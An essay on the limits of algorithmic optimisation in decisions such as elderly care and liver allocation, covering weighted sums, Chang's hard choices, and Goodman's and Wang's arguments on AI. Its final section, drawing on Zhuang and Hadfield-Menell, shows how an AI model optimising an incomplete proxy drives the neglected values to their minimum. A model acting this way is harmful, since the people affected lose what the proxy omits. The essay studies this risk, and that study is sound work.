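# The limits of algorithmic optimisation in decisions that should remain with people

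## What it means to optimise a decision

Optimisation means choosing, from a set of options, the one that scores highest on a numerical measure. According to *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023), linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, rose to prominence during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union looked for the best way to spread limited budgets over tasks as varied as timber production and the allocation of air forces. Firms now use computers to optimise delivery routes, investment portfolios and the order of posts in a social media feed. People can apply the same procedure to a patient's treatment, a prisoner's release or where an old person should live. But a single number may fail to represent what they value, and some choices may belong to a person even where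 the procedure would produce a good result.

### The definition and its assumptions

Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, define optimisation as choosing an x from a set M such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M. M is the set of options, and f is the objective function, which gives each option a single number. Laufer and colleagues add constraints to the definition. These are conditions, such as a budget ceiling or a legal minimum, and an option that fails to meet one is excluded however high it scores.

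The number being optimised is often a proxy, a quantity used in place of what people care about because it is easier to measure. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a British civil service handbook from the Government Analysis Function, gives the example of using distance to the nearest trunk road as a proxy for good transport connections. A proxy can differ from what it stands for, sometimes with serious consequences.

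Using an objective function also commits its user to two assumptions about value. Completeness holds that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity holds that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Numbers have both properties, so anyone who scores the options has accepted both assumptions, knowingly or not. Completeness is more disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that most applications of preference logic take it for granted. However, the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory reports that many philosophers deny that rationality requires it. On their view, a person may have no judgement about some pairs of options. Hard choices, in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good, would directly contradict completeness.

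### A worked example

Suppose an elderly woman can no longer manage alone and must choose between a nursing home, a sheltered flat and her own home. Someone has rated each option out of ten for safety and for independence. The most common way to combine such ratings is a weighted sum, which multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds the results. If safety has weight w and independence has weight 1 − w, the nursing home scores 3 + 6w, the sheltered flat 5 + 2w and her own home 7 − w.

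| Option | Safety | Independence | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 4/7 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.43 | 7.2 |
| Sheltered flat | 7 | 5 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.14 | 6.4 |
| Own home with visits | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.43 | 6.3 |

The nursing home scores higher than her own home when 3 + 6w exceeds 7 − w, which happens when w is above 4/7. Below that weight, her own home ranks first. The flat never ranks first, because it beats her own home only when w is above 2/3 and the nursing home only when w is below 1/2. It comes closest at w = 4/7, where it scores two-sevenths of a point less than the other two.

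Yet the flat is a sensible place to live. It is safer than her own home and leaves her freer than the nursing home would. It is undominated (or Pareto-optimal), meaning that no other option beats it on one consideration without losing on another. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a paper on software that helps managers steer such trade-offs, uses the term "unsupported" for undominated options that no weighted sum can select. The flat is one of these. On a graph with safety on the horizontal axis and independence on the vertical, it lies below the straight line from her own home to the nursing home. At a safety of 7, the line is at an independence of 5⅔, while the flat is at 5. A blend of two parts home to one part nursing home would therefore beat the flat, but that blend is not one of her options.

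*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of structural design, states the standard general result as two theorems. If every weight is positive, the top-scoring option is always undominated. The converse, that any undominated option scores highest under some set of weights, is guaranteed only if a convexity condition holds, which means roughly that the outer edge of the attainable results has no dents. A short list of separate options often fails to meet this condition.

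This fault lies with one formula, the weighted sum. The flat wins under a rule that requires a safety score of at least 7 and then maximises independence. It also wins under a rule that measures how far each option falls short of the best available score on each consideration, then picks the option whose larger shortfall is smallest. The nursing home is four points short on independence, her own home three points short on safety, and the flat two points short on each. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested four kinds of formula on two artificial trade-off curves, moving the weight or other setting from 0.01 to 0.99 in small steps. On the curve shaped like the care example, the weighted sum selected only the extremes at every weight, while the other three kinds of formula could reach compromises in between. Engineers call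 the weighted sum fully compensatory because a large enough gain on one consideration can always make up for a loss on another. Choosing a formula partly means deciding whether that is true of the values in question.

The ratings matter as much as the formula. The Government Analysis Function's handbook recommends using a curve to convert raw performance into value. In its example, an emergency call service gains 50 points of value by going from 80 to 100 calls an hour, but only about 10 by going from 180 to 200. Perhaps the woman values independence in the same way, and escaping the nursing home's routines matters more to her than the last bit of freedom her own home would give. The flat's independence rating should then be higher than 5, and if it is above 5⅔, the flat wins at some weights. Or the assessor may have rated her own home too generously. If its independence rating were 6 instead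 of 7, all three options would tie at equal weights. So the example shows that a very common formula can pass over a reasonable option whatever the weights, but not that every formula would.

It also shows how easily people misread weights. At a weight of 4/7 on safety, the three points of safety gained by moving from her own home to the nursing home cancel out the four points of independence lost. A reader could mistake that weight for a judgement that safety matters somewhat more than independence. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a British government guide, insists that weights must not be based on importance alone. A family buying a car may care about safety above all, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, safety should carry little weight in the choice. The guide also works through a case in which raising one criterion's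 weight from 50 to 60 per cent, at the expense of two others, changes the leading option. The option that led by 85 to 78.5 then trails by 82.5 to 83.

A weighted sum is also valid only if the rate at which someone would trade one consideration for another stays the same whatever the level of a third. This condition matters especially for personal decisions. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for the words "it depends". If the woman says that how much safety she would give up for independence depends on whether she will have company, a weighted sum of the three misdescribes what she wants.

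### Judgements made before the computation

Laufer and colleagues follow an optimisation through modelling, measurement, computing and application, and find that people make value judgements at every stage. Most of these judgements come before any computer runs.

Laufer and colleagues start with the objective. In the woman's case, somebody decided to count safety and independence but not living near her friends. Such an omission may be careless or deliberate, and the finished model does not show which. Somebody also decides whether to maximise a value or treat it as a constraint. Laufer and colleagues compare a city that lets private companies run its transport for profit, subject to a minimum level of service in poor districts, with a city whose public agency maximises access within a budget. Both cities include access and thrift in their models, but their bus services may be very different.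 Values treated as constraints tend to be met only at the minimum, as when a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats builds exactly the required number. Similarly, if the care model maximises independence subject to a safety score of at least 6, it selects the woman's own home, which has a safety score of exactly 6.

The list of options contains three arrangements. It leaves out moving in with her daughter and staying in her own home with a carer at night, perhaps because the council will not pay for the carer. Whoever draws up the list treats some things as open to choice and others as fixed, without asking who controls the decision or whether they should. They may also overlook the different interests involved. The council has a budget and the family has its worries, and a single objective function may serve one of them without this being obvious.

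Measurement error is also a problem, because optimisation tends to favour options that have been overrated. According to Laufer and colleagues, early users of portfolio optimisation in finance found that the method put the most money into the assets whose returns they had estimated least accurately. The same reasoning applies to any set of uncertain ratings. An option can rank first because it is good or because somebody overrated it, so the top score is more likely than the others to be too high.

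With three options, the computation is trivial. For larger problems, modellers often solve an easier problem instead or accept an approximate answer. Calling the result "optimal" is misleading unless they state how far it might be from the true optimum.

That word causes the final problem on the list, the habit of treating an optimal decision as a justified one. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem, given a suitable objective and a narrow enough set of options. In the care example, three rules that each have some merit make different options optimal. Adding the ratings at equal weights favours her own home, minimising the larger shortfall favours the flat, and putting safety first, with independence used only to break ties, favours the nursing home.

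None of this justifies deciding by instinct. A daughter or social worker who relies on a general impression also leaves things out and weighs some considerations against others, but keeps no record of doing so. With a formula, people can at least see those judgements and object to them.

### Three limits

Carissimo and Korecki sort the difficulties by their source. The object limit concerns what the model leaves out. Social life is open, meaning that influences from outside any boundary the modeller draws keep affecting what happens inside it. Some of its effects also appear only after the period the model covers. A woman's health, for example, may decline two years after a move in ways that no assessment on the day could have captured. Carissimo and Korecki argue that a difficulty remains even if everything in nature is computation, which might suggest that a perfect model must exist. They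 point out that an optimisation still has to stop somewhere, and that for some systems no one can know in advance how long to watch before everything relevant has happened.

The objective limit concerns who picks the objective function, f. An optimiser cannot supply its own goal, and using a second optimiser to choose the goal only raises the question of what the second one should maximise. Where several goals conflict, the mathematics can identify the undominated options but cannot choose among them. The claim that "choosing is a moral process, not a computational one" is right about how people settle their preferences, but it is too broad, since a person whose preferences are already settled could give them to a machine and let it choose.

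The process limit is that optimising can change the thing being optimised. A toy example is a search for the heaviest fish in an aquarium. When the fish are lifted out and weighed, some defecate and others stress-eat, which changes their weights. A serious example is the SAT, the American university admissions test, which is meant to find the best students. Pupils respond by studying the test format or cheating, and because tutoring costs money, the score comes to measure family wealth as well as ability. In elderly care, optimising could change the options themselves. If a council placed everyone by a weighted sum, and most people's ratings looked like this woman's, the sheltered flats would stand empty and eventually close.

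The evidence for these limits consists of examples and conceptual argument. Two of the three limits also apply to human deciders: a doctor's picture of a patient is incomplete, and pupils would cram for an interview if interviews decided admission. Only a comparison can show whether people cope better with an incomplete picture than algorithms do. The objective limit is different because somebody has to choose the goal, however good the machine becomes.

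### Representing, choosing well and being entitled to choose

People who argue about algorithms and human choice tend not to separate three questions. The first is whether any function can represent the values at stake. The second is whether the algorithm chooses well, which usually means better than the people who would otherwise decide. The third is who is entitled to choose.

The answers can vary independently. Even if the woman's preferences are complete and transitive, and a program predicts them without error, so that it represents her values and chooses well, it is still an open question whether the council may move her on its recommendation without asking her. Her values might also be impossible to score, and she might still be within her rights to let a program, or a coin, decide. Evidence that algorithms predict better than experts is relevant to whether they choose well. It is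 relevant to who is entitled to choose only for someone who thinks that the better chooser always has that right.

Who is entitled to make a decision depends heavily on whose life is at issue. If a woman chooses her own living arrangements, she is both the decision-maker and the decision subject, the person the choice is about. Letting a program advise her or choose for her raises questions about personal autonomy, of which philosophers give competing accounts. If a hospital discharge team or a council panel decides, she is only the decision subject. If the panel uses software to decide, replacing it with a conscientious official would put a human being in charge without giving the choice back to her.

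Official practice can easily leave out the person a decision is about. The procedure described by the Government Analysis Function formally builds only the preferences of a chosen group of "decision stakeholders" into the model, and the handbook suggests that it is often appropriate for people with a strategic view of the problem to set the weights. That may be reasonable when choosing a road scheme, but in the care example it would let people who will never live in the nursing home decide how much weight to give independence. Carissimo and Korecki think it reasonable for those most affected by the consequences to decide what is important, which here would mean the woman.

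## Choices in which no option is best

The weighted sum did not select the sheltered flat, but a different formula did. Some philosophers think that for certain choices, no formula that gives each option a single number can work, because the options have no ranking for the numbers to represent. Their argument starts with what happens when one of two options is slightly improved.

### The small improvement argument

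The best-known version is by Ruth Chang, who holds Oxford's chair of jurisprudence. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, imagines someone choosing a dessert purely by how it tastes to her at that moment. She tries a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. The kitchen then adds whipped cream to the pie. The pie is now tastier than it was, yet she still does not find it tastier than the sorbet. With A for the plain pie, A+ for the pie with cream and B for the sorbet, the argument runs:

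1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, B could take A's place in step 2, and A+ would be better than B. Step 3 denies this, so A and B are not equally good.

A choice between pie and another dessert is trivial, but it is still hard if neither is better and they are not equal. One way to test whether two options are equal is to improve one slightly. If it does not become better than the other, they were not equal. Every step has to compare the options in the same respect, here taste. A five-pound note under the pie plate would make the pie more attractive, but it would prove nothing about how the two desserts taste. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies the same test to a choice between working as a musician and working as an accountant. An extra $500 a year makes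 the accounting job better than it was, but not necessarily better than the music job.

No objective function f can reproduce these judgements if a higher number always means a better option and equal numbers mean equally good ones. Step 1 rules out both f(A) > f(B) and f(A) < f(B), so f(A) = f(B). Step 2 requires f(A+) > f(A), so f(A+) > f(B), which contradicts step 3. A finer scale does not help, because the proof uses only the order of the numbers.

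A programmer could settle for scores that are merely consistent with the preferences the diner stated. If plain pie scores 1, pie with cream 2 and sorbet 1.5, an optimiser will never serve plain pie when it could serve pie with cream. But these scores also rank the sorbet above plain pie and below pie with cream, and the diner made neither judgement. A score of 0.9 or 2.1 for the sorbet would fit her stated preferences equally well. The scores add to her judgements without contradicting them, and the additions determine which dessert she gets.

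Another repair is to count an option as better only when its score is higher by more than some margin m, but this fails once both desserts can improve. With a margin of 1, scores of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A+ reproduce the diner's judgements. Now let B+ be the sorbet with fresh mint, which is better than B but not better than A. Writing f for the score, the two improvements require f(A+) > f(A) + m and f(B+) > f(B) + m, so f(A+) + f(B+) must be greater than f(A) + f(B) + 2m. But A+ is not better than B and B+ is not better than A, so f(A+) ≤ f(B) + m and f(B+) ≤ f(A) + m. The same sum can therefore be at most f(A) + f(B) + 2m, which is a contradiction.

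### Plural values and hard choices

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure and that some conflicts between them cannot end without a real loss, a view known as value pluralism. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on aligning AI with human values, infers that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function (an objective function that scores how much someone values each option) can represent those values completely. On this view, the paper adds, more research would not reveal the correct weights for these values, because there are none.

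Options that serve different values can still be comparable. Chang points out that nobody has a unit for comparing a slice of apple pie with a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement plainly contributes more to a person's life. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes a similar point about shopping. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper still has a utility function if her preferences over baskets of fruit are complete and transitive. She must be able to rank, for example, three apples and four oranges against one apple and seven oranges. Plural values often make choices hard, but someone still has to apply the small improvement test to the particular options.

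### Why the options might not rank

Philosophers disagree about what the test detects, and their explanations have different implications for how an optimiser should be designed. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) describes three established explanations (ignorance, incomparability and vagueness) before defending her own.

If ignorance is the explanation, one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but the chooser cannot tell which. This is the most encouraging answer for an optimiser because a true ranking exists. Better data or a better model might find it, and in the meantime a program can treat the choice as one under uncertainty. Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons. A diner who has tasted two desserts has all the information she needs to judge whether she finds one tastier. Chang thinks that someone comparing a week of severe pain with a year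 of moderate headaches could likewise know all the relevant facts and still find that neither is less painful. The reply is persuasive for desserts, but less so for an elderly woman who has never lived in a nursing home and may be wrong about how she would find it. Chang accepts that ignorance usually accompanies hard choices and denies only that it explains them all.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that some options are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them, but that people can still choose rationally among them. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear is enough to justify taking it. Chang objects that if the want already counted in the original comparison, Raz counts it twice, and if it had no bearing on that comparison, he has changed the question. But football leagues count goals twice, first to decide each match and then, as goal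 difference, to separate teams level on points, and few people object. If Raz is right, an optimiser can discard every option that is worse than another and then ask the person what she wants. But if Chang is right about incomparability, there is no further reason to prefer any of the remaining options, and a random choice among them is as good as any other.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, explains hard cases by vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and in them it is neither true nor false that one option is better than the other. This account would suit existing practice fairly well. A programmer who sets the weight on safety at 0.55 would be making a vague term precise in one of several permissible ways, and would only have to say openly that the figure is a stipulation. Chang's main objection is that hard choices would then no longer be hard, because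 anyone may settle a borderline case however they like, and a choice between two careers does not seem to be like that.

Chang's argument for her own view is weakest against the claim that hard cases are vague. She grants that the small improvement argument is, by itself, consistent with vagueness, and *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* lists many philosophers, including Broome, who favour indeterminacy of some kind. She therefore relies on a further argument. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Suppose the sculptor improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. This resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Elson (2014), in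 *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the resemblance is fatal, because the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable" itself, and Chang's defence covers only one of the two ways in which vagueness could undermine it.

Chang explains these cases by arguing that the options are on a par. In her account, the difference in value between two options can have a size and a direction. It has both when one option is better, and neither when the options are equally good. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither option. She suggests that parity arises between options that have very different qualities but are "in the same neighbourhood" of value overall, such as two B-grade essays, one original but undeveloped and the other solid but derivative.

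Parity also complicates the seemingly safe step of removing dominated options. Suppose two sheltered flats are on a par for company and for surroundings, and one has the better kitchen. A program might delete the other flat under the rule that an option can be removed if a rival is no worse in any respect and better in one. Chang rejects that principle, because "no worse" includes "on a par", and differences that favour neither side do not cancel out as equalities do. The deletion would be justified only if the flats were equally good for company and surroundings.

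None of these explanations has won general acceptance. The small improvement test is therefore better evidence that a single ranking is missing or unavailable than evidence for any explanation of why. Whether a machine may choose at random depends on which explanation is correct. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, holds that random selection is always permissible, as far as the options themselves are concerned, under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never permissible when the options are on a par.

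### A hard limit, or a reason to stop and ask

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that some options are on a par and argues that there are therefore choices AI cannot and should not resolve. Machine learning adjusts a system until its results score well on an objective function. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, researchers often adopt what Rich Sutton, one of the field's founders, calls the reward hypothesis: that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. Goodman argues that this hypothesis is false of options that are on a par. His main example is conflicting definitions of fairness.

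Goodman also objects to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's plan for machines to infer what people value by watching what they choose. Someone who takes the pie may think it better than the sorbet, equal to it or on a par with it, and her choice doesn't show which. Her preference may also not exist until she chooses, so there would be nothing to infer beforehand. Goodman cites psychological research in which people rank the same things differently depending on whether the experimenter asks them to choose or to name a price. Those reversals suggest that people construct some preferences on the spot, but they could equally be mistakes, so they lend little support to parity in particular.

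Goodman's step from "no single number can represent this choice" to "AI cannot resolve it" is also open to challenge, since a program need not rely on a single number. He concludes that handing over such choices is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable", but if it were impossible, no moral rule against it would be needed. Kozlovski puts the worry better. Writing an algorithm that picks between the musician's life and the accountant's would be easy, but the person who followed it would lose the chance to decide which kind of life to lead. Kozlovski thinks this loss would remain however sophisticated the algorithm became.

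Chang's conclusions about AI have shifted. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) argued that if people cannot teach machines to internalise human values, they must ensure that AI is of limited use. In a later chapter, *Human in the Loop!*, she considers it futile to restrict machines to giving advice, since banks' algorithms have determined for years who qualifies for a mortgage. She proposes that designers build machines to recognise hard choices, so that a person can supply what the calculation lacks. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she called this expensive but necessary and compared it to repairing a machine whose designers had left out the possibility of a tie.

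On Chang's account, the person choosing supplies a commitment. She distinguishes reasons that the world gives us from reasons that we create by an act of will. Suppose a law career offers financial security, a philosophy career offers intellectual excitement, and the given reasons for each are on a par. Someone who commits to security creates a new reason to become a lawyer, and may thereby have most reason to do so. The power is limited, since nobody can will themselves a reason to commit murder. A commitment needs no one else's acceptance, unlike a promise, and its maker can withdraw it later.

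This also explains why Chang does not think prediction is enough. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an account of a talk Chang gave at Oxford in February 2025, Cheng reports her view that a machine might predict how someone would commit, but that human and machine values will diverge if the person never does commit. If a program forecasts that the woman will commit to independence, and the council acts on the forecast, she has not yet made independence the thing she lives by. Chang's practical proposal survives fairly well even if, as a sceptic could say, the woman creates no reasons when she commits and merely makes up her mind, because she still has to make up her mind and a forecast does not do that for her.

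### Detecting a hard choice and resolving it

Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, presented *AI Agents and Hard Choices* at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Wang divides the difficulty into two problems. The identification problem is that current AI agents cannot tell a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference. The resolution problem is that, even if they could, they would be able to form a preference only by picking arbitrarily.

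A weighted sum cannot identify hard choices because it always produces a winner or a tie. Listing the undominated options also fails, because the list mixes hard choices with easy ones and with ties. If cake counts as a good, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both undominated, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Two baskets of fruit between which a shopper is exactly indifferent are also both undominated. Wang argues that no later step in the usual procedure separates these cases.

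His best example is the allocation of donated livers. Sharing them over longer distances gives the sickest patients fairer access wherever they live, but it increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used historical American registry data to simulate hundreds of policies across seven distribution schemes. One policy ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how transplants were distributed by severity of illness. They plotted the policies for which no alternative did better on one measure without doing worse on another, and left the choice among them to policymakers.

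The example shows that designers partly decide where a hard choice occurs. Once a policy is in force, it produces a single ranking of patients for each liver, and nobody at the hospital faces a dilemma about how much distance should count, because people faced that question earlier, when they chose the penalty. Wang contrasts this with self-driving cars, whose software picks a path by minimising a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other terms. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk on the road. People settle the trade-off in advance in both cases, but those who set the liver policy can see that they are doing so.

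Wang accepts much of Goodman's and Chang's conclusion but criticises how they reach it. They do not say which kinds of AI they mean, and neither deals with advanced language models, although Goodman wrote before ChatGPT. They do not explain why a machine must recognise hard choices when people have long relied on older software that could not. They define hard choices by the reasons an agent responds to, then apply the definition to systems that, in Wang's view, respond to no reasons. He also says that they offer no constructive proposal, which is unfair to Chang, since he reports her suggestion that the machine halt and await human input. However, she does not supply a mechanism for detecting when to halt. His stronger objection is that halting is sometimes useless, since a car that returned control to its driver at every hard choice would be dangerous.

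One of his reasons for wanting machines to detect hard choices concerns trust. He suggests that people would distrust an agent that never found anything hard, just as they would distrust someone who saw no difficulty in the dilemma of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. That may be true, but it concerns how people feel about the agent, not how well it chooses. The point about data is stronger. A man who books Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily or talked himself into it, and the booking looks the same in each case. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises a related problem with the preference data that developers use to align AI systems. Raters must generally say which of two answers they prefer and cannot report that they are unable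 to compare them, so a system trained on their choices learns a ranking even where they had none.

Language models are a difficult case for this argument, because a good one can generate an explanation of why the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona is hard. Wang replies that the model has no holiday at stake and imitates a decision-maker by predicting text. Developers do balance several aims when they train such models, but they combine those aims into a single reward score. Wang also rejects treating a model's statistical uncertainty about its next word as a sign of a hard choice, since ignorance and exact ties produce the same uncertainty. He allows that a model could in theory learn to label the choices people find hard, but doubts that this would work in practice, because few people can reliably distinguish a hard choice from indifference or doubt.

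That last doubt seems overstated. The diner could report that cream on the pie made no difference to her choice without knowing the word "incommensurable", and Chang cites experiments by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter suggesting that people do make such judgements. A language model could put the same questions to the person it is advising. The answers would distinguish a hard choice from a tie, though they would not show whether parity, vagueness or ignorance was responsible. Wang's argument about language models is conceptual and he ran no test of this kind, so it shows less about what the models can detect than about whether they have anything of their own to choose between.

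### Sets of objective functions

Wang also sketches a solution in which the agent has many objective functions instead of one, each with slightly different weights, and ranks one option above another only when all the functions do. He takes the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that a choice is hard when it is permissible to prefer either option, and who compare a torn individual to a jury whose members disagree.

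In the care example, suppose the woman considers any weight on safety from 0.5 to 0.6 reasonable. At 0.5, her own home scores 6.5 and the nursing home 6.0. At 0.6, the nursing home leads by 6.6 to 6.4. The winner depends on the weight, so the program leaves the pair unranked. If the nursing home's safety rating rises from 9 to 9.1, its scores become 6.05 and 6.66. It now scores higher than before at every weight, but it still loses to her own home at 0.5, so the pair stays unranked. The program has reproduced the small improvement pattern with ordinary arithmetic. A larger improvement, such as raising the nursing home's independence rating from 3 to anything above 4, would end the deadlock because the nursing home would then win at every weight in the range.

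The method works for any finite list of options, as long as "better than" is transitive. There is then a set of functions that all rank one option above another exactly when it is better. Goodman's hard limit therefore applies to single objective functions, not to everything a computer can represent.

But someone has to choose the set, and small differences in it can change the result. If the range ran from 0.5 to 0.57, her own home would score highest at every weight, and the program would no longer identify the choice as hard. The woman is unlikely to have a view on whether the highest reasonable weight is 0.57 or 0.6. The set also has the same faults as its members. If they are all weighted sums, the program still rules out the sheltered flat.

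Disagreement within the set also does not show why the options fail to rank. Wang says his proposal differs from robust optimisation, an engineering technique that also uses a range of weights, because robust optimisation assumes that one weight is correct but unknown. Yet the two methods can involve identical calculations. Chang objected as early as 2002 that partial orderings, which leave some pairs unranked, do not capture the full range of attitudes a rational person can take. If she is right, a program could flag the woman's choice correctly without indicating whether tossing a coin would be acceptable.

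A simple rule can settle a flagged choice, but different rules can select different options. One rule takes the middle weight, 0.55, at which her own home wins by 6.45 to 6.3. Another compares each option's lowest score within the range, and her own home wins again, by 6.4 to 6.0. If the top of the range rises to 0.65, the nursing home wins at the new middle weight, by 6.45 to 6.425, but her own home still has the better lowest score, by 6.35 to 6.0. A third rule keeps to a default option unless the alternative is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which replaces the single payoff with a list of several, assumes that people choose this way. Under this rule, the woman stays at home if staying is the default, and moves if the default is a bed the hospital has already booked.

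This framework can represent a commitment. If the woman commits to independence, she might reject any weight on safety above 0.55. Her own home then ranks first, and a program can apply the narrower range to later decisions. But the original set did not require her to narrow it that way. Sets of functions can therefore detect hard choices, given a sensible range of weights, but they do not resolve them in Wang's sense, in which the agent forms a preference by deliberating about its aims.

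Wang takes it as fact that no current system can revise its own aims as people do. Some systems modify their reward functions, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. He doubts that removing this restriction would be wise. A machine free to change its goals to settle a hard choice might change them in ways its makers never intended, and its decisions would be harder to explain.

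### Whose commitment counts

People often don't make the commitments Chang admires. They choose the nearest flat or their father's profession. Chang calls this drifting and remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters." She considers it rational, since a drifter goes against none of the reasons the world has given her. This weakens the case against delegating such choices to a program. If a student may drift into law to please her parents, it is hard to see why she may not do so because a program suggested it. Chang can answer that a drifter still chooses intentionally and could have committed, but the same can be true of someone who accepts a program's suggestion.

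Arbitrary picking is also less of a problem in some cases than in others. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, but thinks it would be inappropriate for Sartre's student. Choosing by chance is quick and easy, and may be fairer than following the preferences of whoever is in charge. It also weakens the connection between the decision-maker and the result, which can be a drawback or a relief. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that such gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome, and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they let people accept these gaps.

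In the interview, Chang explained the danger of forced rankings by comparing AI to well-meaning parents who decide that their child should be a doctor, marry a particular girl and move to a particular city. None of these choices has to be bad, but the child ends up as the person the parents wanted. The analogy is good, but because the parents are human, replacing a machine with a person would not prevent whatever wrong they do. The analogy supports leaving the choice with the person whose life it is.

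Chang's theory of commitment, which holds that people create reasons for themselves by committing, supports the same conclusion. If a social worker commits to safety, she may acquire a reason to run her own life cautiously, but it is hard to see how her commitment could make the nursing home the better place for someone else. A machine that detected the hard choice and passed it to the social worker would satisfy a requirement for human input, but only the woman's own commitment could settle the matter, so the machine ought to pass the question to her. If she would rather not decide, she can ask her daughter or the program to pick without accepting a worse option, because her options are on a par.

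Commitment cannot settle who gets a liver, because patients' commitments conflict and there are too few organs to honour them all. Kozlovski extends the idea of commitment to groups, asking whether "we as a society" give priority to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. But a society has no single will of the kind Chang describes, and any policy it adopts will bind people who would have committed to something else. Their acceptance has to depend on how the policy was made and whether they can challenge it. That is a reason for officials to choose the distance penalty openly and in advance and let a program apply it, so that no surgeon has to decide how much fairness between regions should count when a liver becomes available.

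## Objectives that leave values out or must combine conflicting ones

When officials set a penalty for distance and let a program allocate donor livers, they rely on their formula to cover everything that matters. If they left something out, the program will repeat the mistake for every patient. They also need one formula for many people whose interests conflict. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have proved theorems about both problems, but how much these theorems show about real decisions depends on the assumptions behind them.

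### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who relies on a machine to improve the world. The person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives the machine a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as possible.

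The model assumes the person has a utility function that ranks every state of the world, so it contains no hard choices. The objective's only fault is that it leaves out some of what the person values.

By Theorem 1, if the process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If one of these attributes were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the process would not have finished.

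Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the machine treats revenue and engagement quality alike, and diversity and well-being alike.

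| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.8 | 6.8 | 2 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, so designers who watch only the proxy see steady progress. Utility, however, rises from 17.6 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. It drops below its starting level only after the proxy has made about 94 per cent of its total gain. An incomplete objective can therefore be useful for a long time before it does harm, so its early success is poor evidence that optimising it further is safe.

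The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives two conditions for unlimited loss. The first is that, for any chosen level of utility, a state moved far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or worse than that level. (Mathematically, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be compact.) This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility or requires giving up more of the others. The second condition is that some neglected attribute has a low enough minimum. However bad the chosen level of utility, a low enough minimum guarantees that optimising the proxy will end below it. If the compactness condition fails, so does this guarantee, and for some incomplete proxies a machine can raise the proxy as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

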